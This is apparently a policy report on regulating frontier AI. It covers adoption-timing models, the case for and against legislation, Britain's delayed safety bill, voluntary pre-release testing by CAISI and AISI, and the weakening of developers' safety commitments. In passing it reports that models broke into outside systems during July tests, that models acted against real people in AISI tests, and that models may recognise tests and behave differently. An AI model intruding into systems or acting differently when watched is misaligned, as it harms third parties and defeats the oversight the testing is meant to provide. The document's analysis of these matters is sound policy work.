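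In this model, an industry should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. The yearly chance of being trapped is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, times the yearly rate at which it would arrive, times the chance that the industry could not switch back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, these are 20%, 5% and 50%, so the chance starts at 0.5% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20% falls to about 8% by Bayes' rule, which makes switching safer.

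With damages of one to five times an industry's output, the best path in the example takes about 40 years to bring the technology to every industry. If the technology improves faster, the best path takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and rapid growth makes a short delay matter less to the long-run benefits. Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax tailored to each industry would correct this. If regulators can't tailor one, they can still improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date.

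The 40-year figure depends on inputs that the two economists chose, and they ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution. They also assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few people use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that this assumption matters a great deal, because if people discover harms only by using AI, a government that delays its use also delays the discovery.

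A small example shows how his argument works. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. A government that could learn nothing should allow it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. Suppose instead that a period of full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and that the government can then withdraw it. At a 40% chance of harm, the government expects to lose 0.6 in the first period. But it also has a 60% chance of finding AI safe and gaining 1 in the second, an expected gain of 0.6 that offsets the loss. So a government that can learn and reverse its decision should accept a chance of harm of up to 40%.

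The result changes if nobody can withdraw the technology. An optimistic government should then slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want a little early use to learn from it. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, the need to learn is never a reason to use the technology sooner.

Gans is thinking mainly of harms such as misinformation and job losses, which depend on how millions of people behave. Dangerous abilities in frontier models seem closer to his laboratory case. OpenAI's July tests, for example, revealed such abilities before any release. That favours caution about release, although the tests themselves harmed an outside company.

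Two more recent papers add that developers know things regulators don't. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that taxes can't fully solve the problem, because a regulator can't see how risky each developer believes its product is. They recommend that the regulator decide whether a system can be released straight to the public or must first go through a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to approve the system or withdraw it.

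*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. It recommends a cap on how fast a company may scale up its technology, which the regulator raises as reassuring evidence comes in. Such a cap gives the best guarantee against the worst case, whatever the company privately knows. It restrains a reckless company and lets one that has seen bad news go slower, which does the public no harm. It is also the only policy with as good a guarantee that a regulator would still want to enforce later, so companies have less reason to gamble on the regulator changing its mind.

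Regulation is useful in all three of these models, in which companies have their own interests. But each model assumes that the regulator can measure what it controls and wants what is best for the public, and many sceptics reject those assumptions.

### The case against legislating

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that most new technologies need no new statute. Dickinson describes a recurring pattern of wonder, fear and then legislation, from the printing press to ChatGPT. He thinks general law was usually adequate, because "Fraud is still fraud" and people who suffer harm can already sue. He also argues that legislators can't gather the detailed, changing knowledge that good rules need, so they lock in early guesses and protect companies that are already large.

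Lawsuits work well for many of the harms AI causes, and a legislator who wants a new law on defamation by chatbots, for example, should have to explain what the courts are getting wrong. Lawsuits work much less well for catastrophes. A court can't collect $1 trillion from a company worth $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company too little reason to prevent the other $900 billion of damage. Victims of an engineered disease might never find out which AI model had helped its makers. Courts also usually act after the harm, and compensation does little for people who have died.

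Compliance costs are a second objection, and some evidence suggests that legal risk can discourage invention. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. The figures quoted for AI are often less relevant. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, mentions a Microsoft report that put the cost to Britain of a five-year delay in rolling out AI at more than £150 billion. Microsoft has a commercial interest in AI adoption, and a law requiring a handful of developers to test their models would not delay adoption across the economy by five years.

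Companies of this size can afford the paperwork. A developer that only just met the spending test for the FRONTIER Act's top tier would be spending more than $3 billion a year on AI, so $50 million of compliance would add about 1.5%. But this does little to answer concerns about delay. If a regulator holds a good model back for three months, everyone who would have used it loses those months of use, and the developer's compliance budget doesn't include that loss.

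Smaller firms may suffer more. Lord Young, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords in June that red tape would favour companies with compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. A high computing threshold largely deals with this, because a start-up that has never trained a frontier model has nothing to file. It will become less effective as computing gets cheaper and more modest companies cross the line, unless officials raise it. Large developers can also use contracts to push their duties onto the small firms that build on their models, and a threshold does not stop that. (Whether large developers help design rules to keep rivals out is a question about their influence on drafting.)

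Politicians in both countries worry about falling behind China. In the same debate Lord Markham, another Conservative, called AI "a winner-takes-all world" and recalled the small Spanish army that defeated the Aztecs with better technology. A safety law need not slow research, however. Testing before release delays the public product, but the developer's own engineers, and the armed forces if they want it, can go on using the model. This is a better reply than the common one that China regulates AI too, because the Chinese rules on public chatbots, in force since 2023, are largely about controlling what those chatbots say. Rules that make developers guard their models against theft would also help to preserve a lead. Still, supporters of a law should admit that a delay of several weeks is a real drawback if the lead over Chinese companies is only a few months.

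Technology statutes also become outdated. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made it a crime to exceed "authorized access" to a computer, but the Supreme Court did not settle until 2021 that this excludes people who misuse information they are entitled to see. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act barely addressed general-purpose models, and legislators had to add rules for them after ChatGPT appeared. The usual remedy is to put broad duties in the statute and let an agency update the details. Dickinson objects that agencies also struggle to update rules. Making a formal rule has become so slow and so open to legal challenge that many agencies turn to informal guidance, which is less transparent and makes them harder to hold to account. The FRONTIER Act's yearly review would help only if the Commerce Department could finish one set of changes before the next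 review began.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason for patience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades. Models may improve quickly, but hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise before they can use them, and safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes could cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to give people time to notice and correct problems. They also doubt that intelligence alone gives a system power over the world, and they object to drastic measures to prevent superintelligence, which could concentrate AI in a few hands and leave society more fragile. They want governments to build resilience instead, for example by strengthening cyber defences.

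Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is convincing for jobs and economic growth. It is less convincing for attacks, because a criminal group can adopt a new tool without the staff retraining that a hospital needs, and the July intrusions came from models still being tested. They can reply that defenders get the same tools, and that the lasting damage in July was small. Critics usually answer that automated research will soon make progress too fast for anyone to adjust, but this is a weak answer for now because it assumes the speed-up that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. Their view is still compatible with some legislation. They favour better evidence about AI's risks, including incident reporting, so they have more in common with supporters of a modest disclosure law than with opponents of all regulation.

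### Britain's wait

Britain has waited to legislate. In opposition, Peter Kyle said Labour would put the voluntary codes for frontier developers "on a statutory footing", according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. He became technology secretary when Labour won the July 2024 election, and that month's King's Speech promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the developers of the most powerful models. The speech did not include a bill, and GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer* reported that the government had pulled one at the last minute without saying why.

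According to Jackson, the legislation would have required developers to keep their November 2023 promise to let governments test their models before release. In November 2024 Kyle said he would bring it in within a year. The draft expected at the end of 2024 never appeared, and neither did a consultation announced for late autumn 2025, as Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill, complained in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not mention the legislation. It included a bill on regulation and growth instead, with powers to let companies test new products under relaxed rules.

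The reasons given for not introducing the promised bill have changed. Early in 2025 anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers were holding it back to please the Trump administration, while the government said it was still refining its proposals. By June 2026 the reason was one of principle. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the Lords that existing regulators should mostly deal with AI "at the point of use", because it has so many uses and each regulator understands its own industry. That is a sensible way to regulate a medical device or a mortgage decision, but the promised law concerned the companies that build the models, and no industry regulator is responsible for dangerous abilities that a model has before anyone uses it. Lord Harper, a Conservative who prefers to rely on existing regulators, pressed her to say why the plan had changed, and she repeated the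 same point.

The summer's incidents changed the government's language more than its plans. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said that people's ability to understand and control AI had to advance along with its capabilities. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He planned to amend a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans had no timetable and placed no obligation on AI developers. Even the duty to report incidents might apply only to their victims.

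On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave another reason, telling the BBC that a law to slow frontier AI would be "counterproductive" if Britain lost access to the best models, which companies develop first in the United States and later in China (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). The concern has some basis. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, although its complaint was mainly about data protection. Yet waiting has not secured access either. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing new frontier models, and it was October before Narayan could announce that AISI had resumed its tests. Reynolds was also responding to a demand for a law to slow AI down, which would go further than the testing law Labour had promised.

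It is hard to name an incident, let alone a catastrophe, that the promised law would have prevented. The July intrusions happened during tests, so a rule about testing before release might well have missed them. A 2024 statute might also have focused on chatbots and barely covered agents. Waiting therefore avoided some possible mistakes. But a law would probably have helped in smaller ways, such as by giving AISI a legal right to see models that developers now show it voluntarily. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) lists other drawbacks of waiting, including uncertainty for investors and the EU's rules becoming the default for companies that work across borders. Both are plausible, but the list doesn't show how large either would be.

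The larger drawback of waiting for the next King's Speech is that a bill would start its passage more than three years after the first promise. Lord Harper warned against repeating the experience of the Online Safety Act, which he said Parliament had spent seven years discussing. According to The Straits Times, Burnham is now working towards an AI agreement at the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027, although he accepts that the world cannot wait until then to act.

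Waiting is most useful when a government settles in advance what it needs to learn and when it will decide. AISI gathered evidence, testing more than 30 models by June, but ministers never published a draft that people could criticise in light of its results. Baroness Harding suggested a more orderly kind of delay, an inquiry like the Warnock committee on human embryology. That inquiry gave Parliament a sound basis for legislation, but it began work in 1982 and the resulting Act passed in 1990, and eight years would be a very long time in AI.

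### Acting early and correcting mistakes

A legislature can also reduce W by making the law easier to change, for example with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Suppose the mistakes in the illustrative law would cost $3 billion, more than the $2 billion gained by acting now. Under the rule, the legislature should wait. But if a sunset clause cut the cost of those mistakes to $1.5 billion by ending a bad law early, the legislature should act now.

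Temporary powers can outlast their sunset clauses, and laws that legislators still support can lapse by accident. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. A 2015 law that protected American companies when they shared information about cyberattacks had support in both parties, but it lapsed in September 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the budget. Congress later revived it temporarily. A frontier safety law could lapse in the same way, and developers might put off expensive safety work if they expected a rule to disappear. A sunset of four or five years, with a vote due well before the last day, would reduce both dangers but not remove them.

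A review date is less drastic than an expiry date. The law stays in force, but officials must examine it by a set time and publish their findings. This avoids accidental expiry, and it is most useful when the agency can then amend its own rules. If only the legislature can make the change, legislators may not have time to act on the review.

The third device is a trigger, which brings a duty into force when a measurable event occurs. Computing thresholds already work this way, but a statute could use better evidence, such as what a model can do in tests. It might require every frontier developer to report its test results now, and require an outside audit only once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable cap is a formal version of this idea. Triggers suit people who doubt that the danger will come, because the heavier duties never start if they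 are right.

Someone has to decide when the trigger has been met, and the developer usually holds the evidence. A company close to the trigger would have a reason to test less thoroughly. The test may also become too easy within months, as AISI's cyber tasks nearly did, or a model may recognise it and behave differently. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, wants the rules to change quickly in response to expert advice from AISI, if necessary through "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers amend an Act of Parliament with much less debate than a new Act would need. These powers would help the law keep up with a fast-moving technology, but they would also let a minister weaken it quickly. In the same debate Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, objected to the government's growth bill because it might let ministers switch off existing laws permanently after a successful trial.

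A trigger can also come too late if the first clear sign of danger is the harm itself. A legislature that fears this can instead have the heavier duties begin on a fixed date unless an independent body finds that they are not yet needed and publishes its reasons.

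## What voluntary cooperation gives a government

Developers have voluntarily let American and British officials test dozens of frontier models before release, though no statute entitles the officials to do so. Both governments have learned a great deal from this testing while their legislatures were still arguing about what a testing law should contain. But Britain lost some of its access in September 2026 and had no legal means of regaining it.

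### How a testing agreement works

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the American testing unit, now called CAISI, in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, outlines the arrangement in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

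The developer gives CAISI access to an unreleased model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals do not hide what it can do. CAISI's staff then examine abilities that bear on national security. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, in classified facilities if necessary. CAISI shares information with the developer, which decides how to respond. NIST calls the resulting changes "voluntary product improvements". CAISI can also keep testing a model after its release.

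AISI works in much the same way and sometimes starts earlier. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

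The public sees only what AISI decides to publish. In April it reported that an early version of Mythos had finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. But in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) declined to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their latest models early, on the grounds that the government does not give a "running commentary".

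Neither CAISI nor AISI can order a developer to fix a fault or to wait until testing is finished. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and AISI had tested more than 30 models by June. These counts are not comparable, since one model can go through several evaluations, and they don't show how often the tests changed anything.

Some government tests have led companies to repair products and safeguards, according to the companies themselves. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that government testers had found a jailbreak serious enough to make it rebuild part of its safeguards. The best example of an effect on timing is OpenAI's two-week limit on the release of GPT-5.6,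 though the full release still went ahead.

### The June executive order

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the security agencies a larger part in this work. Officials had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

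*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) also required officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. Early access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

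An earlier draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still take part. The full 30 days is long enough for automated hacking tests, but tight for anything like the biology trial with novices, which needed weeks of practical work. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon, but mediocre at hacking, would not be a covered model.

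The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the final text forbid such a system. Developers therefore keep control of their release dates, as the law firm WilmerHale confirms in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*.

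But the clause restricts only that section of the order. Congress could still create a licence, and agencies kept their powers under older statutes. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign access to two models, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). WilmerHale also expects that the voluntary terms may become part of government purchasing rules. A company that wants federal contracts might then find the framework hard to refuse.

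### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" as their name for AI in general, so the title does not refer only to systems that surpass people.) According to Infosecurity Magazine, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

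1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
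4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way. But a bank's regulator can inspect the results and punish failures, while the accord provides for no such regulator. It uses the word "should", and Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Press accounts of the short text mention no penalty, deadline or duty to show an audit to the government or the public.

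They also mention no rule on who chooses the auditor. A company free to choose could look for a lenient one. Leaving the choice to the administration would also be difficult, because officials have distrusted many of the most experienced evaluators over their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction from AI. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, once dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". So the president's endorsement of such assessments was a real change, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to use independent evaluators.

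People at the signing disagreed about what the accord had settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord allows that it "may make sense to codify" the measures one day, but does not specify when or why.

### Whether companies kept earlier promises

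The signatories have a record on such promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including on outside testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to join, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

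A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they were doing, and companies have good reason to keep some of their defences secret. A few signatories barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect. OpenAI might have taken the same steps without making a promise, so its high score doesn't prove that the promise worked. Wang and colleagues could not resolve these doubts because nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments. They regard this lack of monitoring as the main flaw in the design.

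The commitments that companies made around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. The signatories, eventually 20 of them, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories had fallen short in some respect. Later that year, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 had still not published one.

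The frameworks that did appear were thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's the highest at 34% and Cohere's the lowest at 8%. The youth of the field explains only part of the shortfall. Those industries have had decades to work out their methods, but a company that copied its competitors' best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure written promises, so a careful company with a vague document would do badly.

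The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. The institute wants slower AI development, and its grades (the highest was Anthropic's C+) rest on the judgement of seven experts. The changes to the pledges are better evidence than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. Competition is one possible explanation for the changes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that once one developer lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

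The most detailed follow-up, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% were weakened, dropped or moved to another document. Including the 173 new commitments among the changes lowers that share to a little under half, so the frameworks were growing even as existing commitments were weakened.

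Zhu also checked whether each developer's own account of a revision disclosed the changes. For 64% of changes, the account did not clearly identify what had changed and in which direction, and for 30% it gave no indication at all. Developers did not clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. One weakened commitment bears directly on government testing. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned this change.

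These figures depend on many subtle judgements about wording. Zhu made them with the help of Claude models, and no second person coded the texts independently. The models disagreed mostly over whether an announcement was clear or only partial, so the 64% is less reliable than the finding that commitments tended to weaken. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives.

### Britain's interrupted access

By the summer of 2026, AISI had better access to frontier models than any other testing body outside the United States. In August, Narayan said Britain was the only country besides the United States that could examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (International Business Times UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). But after the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, delegates from several countries' safety institutes met in Seoul and asked for earlier warning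 of such moves (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations. It had not given the model to AISI first, although it had given comparable American bodies access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

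Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". Such a policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access to Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished with those models first.

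The stated reason is serious, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is a danger to American networks, and each additional organisation that holds it could leak it. But the rule lets CAISI test first, although it has only about an eighth of AISI's budget. If the Americans use their whole window and the developer then releases the model, AISI can test it only after the public or the approved partners have it. By then developers can still fix faults but can no longer prevent the first misuse. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent", partly because AISI has more capacity than CAISI.

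On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Gemini is Google's, but the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement was good evidence that AISI was testing models again, but it did not show that Britain had regained the access it had in June or could keep it.

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute dependent on companies volunteering "has no teeth", and called for compulsory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, doubted that Britain could rely on AISI for more than two years, because the US government increasingly treats its country's lead in AI as a security asset. A British law would address Newton-Rex's criticism better than McBride's, because it could ban the sale of untested models in Britain but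 could not make the US government allow the tests. If the US government blocked a test that Britain required, the developer would probably comply with the US and withhold the model from Britain.

The EU has the strongest AI law of any of these governments, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. The comparison is limited because ENISA does not enforce the AI law.

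### What a government gains, and on what terms

A government can arrange cooperation within weeks and renegotiate it when the technology changes. CAISI has already revised its first two agreements, while Britain has yet to publish a draft of its promised testing law. Officials also get things that would be hard to specify in a statute, such as unfinished models and informal help from the engineers who built them. A company compelled by law might send only what the law lists and have a lawyer check each answer. De Zoete told the committee that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent the largest jumps in ability.

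This access has taught governments things they would not otherwise know. AISI discovered that models had acted against real people during its tests, which it could do only because developers had handed the models over. Staff who have spent three years testing frontier systems would also make a future regulator much more competent than one starting from nothing. But these benefits don't depend on the arrangement staying voluntary. Bank supervisors and aviation inspectors have legal powers and still get a good deal of informal help from the companies they oversee.

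Coverage is uneven because voluntary agreements bind only the companies that sign them. Meta was not among the three developers in CAISI's May announcement. Microsoft was, but it did not sign the September accord. Evidence is mixed on whether the companies with the weakest safety practices stay away. Wang and colleagues found that the earliest signatories of the 2023 commitments tended to score best, but xAI, which received an F from the Future of Life Institute, has a testing agreement.

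Secrecy weakens the arrangement further. A legislator who knows that CAISI has carried out 40 evaluations can't tell from this whether the models were safe, or whether the developers acted on what CAISI found. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published jailbreak is useful to attackers, but officials could brief a committee in private. Committees can find it hard even to get a meeting. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter to de Zoete, the Commons committee's chair complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet, and had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. Publicity about an agreement can also persuade people that a company is doing more than it is.

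### The threat of a law

Many people in government assume that companies cooperate because they fear something worse. A simple comparison shows when this would be true. A company has a reason to keep a promise if

k < b + q × C

Here k is the cost to the company of keeping the promise, and b is what it gains directly from cooperating, such as expert testing, a better reputation or government contracts. C is the cost to the company of the law it fears, and q is how much its refusal would raise the chance of that law. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping the promise means a delay that costs the company $300 million, that cooperation is worth $100 million to it, and that the law would cost it $2 billion. The threat of the law is then enough to make cooperation worthwhile only if refusing would raise the chance of the law by more than ten percentage points.

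So developers are likely to keep easy promises even under a weak threat of legislation, but burdensome ones only under a strong threat. The record fits this fairly well. Lending a model to government testers is a small burden, and most developers have gone on doing it. A company that stopped development while competitors carried on could lose its business, and four leading developers have retreated from promises to stop. Because a law would usually bind every developer, each company also has a reason to leave the more burdensome cooperation to the others.

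The history of the testing agreements suggests that a threat may help start cooperation without being needed to sustain it. OpenAI and Anthropic made their agreements with the US government in the same week of August 2024 that California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers. The governor vetoed the bill a month later, but the agreements continued, even under a new president who opposed regulation. So for testing, b was probably large enough by itself. The threat explanation better fits the timing of OpenAI's delay to GPT-5.6, because the government had just cut off two of Anthropic's models. But OpenAI had reason to fear an existing power that the government had just used, and the prospect of a statute several years away would have worried it much less.

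Britain provides a recent example of a weak threat. In August 2026 Narayan said that ministers would consider binding rules if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. Within weeks Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. The warning included no date and no test for deciding when the arrangements had failed, and the government had already put off its bill for two years. Pressure from Washington had also made cooperating with London less attractive, so even a credible British threat might not have been enough.

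A government that wants to use the threat of law could publish the bill in advance and say what would prompt it to legislate, such as a developer releasing a frontier model without allowing a fixed number of days for testing. Companies would then have a clear reason to keep cooperating, and Parliament could criticise the text before it was needed. The bill would have to allow for refusals caused by a foreign government, or ministers could be obliged to punish a company for following American instructions.

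## Taking developers' advice while guarding against capture

Most of what legislators know about frontier models comes from the companies that build them. OpenAI explained how its models had broken into Hugging Face, and AISI's directors relied partly on developers' figures when they warned the British prime minister about automated research. A committee that refused to talk to developers would have to write rules on testing without knowing which tests exist, how long they take or what they miss. One contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* calls it "a dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI without working closely with the people who build it.

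But a company that supplies the facts also chooses which ones to supply, and it has a lot to gain or lose from what the legislature does with them. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, and it can happen without bribery or even dishonesty.

### How dependence turns into influence

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. Dickinson quotes his conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler reasoned that governments can give companies things that no customer can, such as a legal barrier to new competitors, so companies will offer politicians money and votes to get them. The public rarely watches closely enough to stop this. Suppose a rule takes $5 from each of 100 million people and gives the resulting $500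 million to one company. Hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting over $5, but the company could spend $50 million on lobbying and still come out $450 million ahead.

Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and sees this as a reason to make fewer such rules. But companies have the same advantage when they want to block a rule that would protect everyone a little, so a legislature that does nothing may also have been captured.

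Companies can also gain influence more subtly, by choosing which information to share. A committee can treat a developer's refusal to publish a test result as a sign that the result was bad, but only if it knows the test was run. A developer might run 20 tests and truthfully describe only the 12 that went well, and a committee with no experts of its own would not know about the other eight.

A company can also supply too much information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument that well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material. A small charity can't afford to check it all.

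Companies can have even more influence over what political scientists call agenda-setting, the stage when people decide what a law should be about. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, for example, limits "safety" to catastrophic risks and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan considers this definition defensible because it covers the worst outcomes. The definition is also convenient for OpenAI, because rules on everyday harms are the ones that impose continuing costs on a company with products to sell.

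People also move between companies and government. AISI hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to lead its research, and he had earlier worked at OpenAI. In October 2025 Rishi Sunak, who had set up AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. Governments need people who have trained large models, and nearly all of them have worked for a developer. Officials who hope to work for a developer later may avoid offending a future employer. Even those who don't may share the assumptions of former colleagues in the industry about which rules are reasonable.

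### What studies of AI policy have found

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, and 13 mentioned advocacy aimed at legislators. Ten described academic capture, in which companies steer research through funding or by promoting particular researchers, and nine described how companies manage information. Seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals too heavily.

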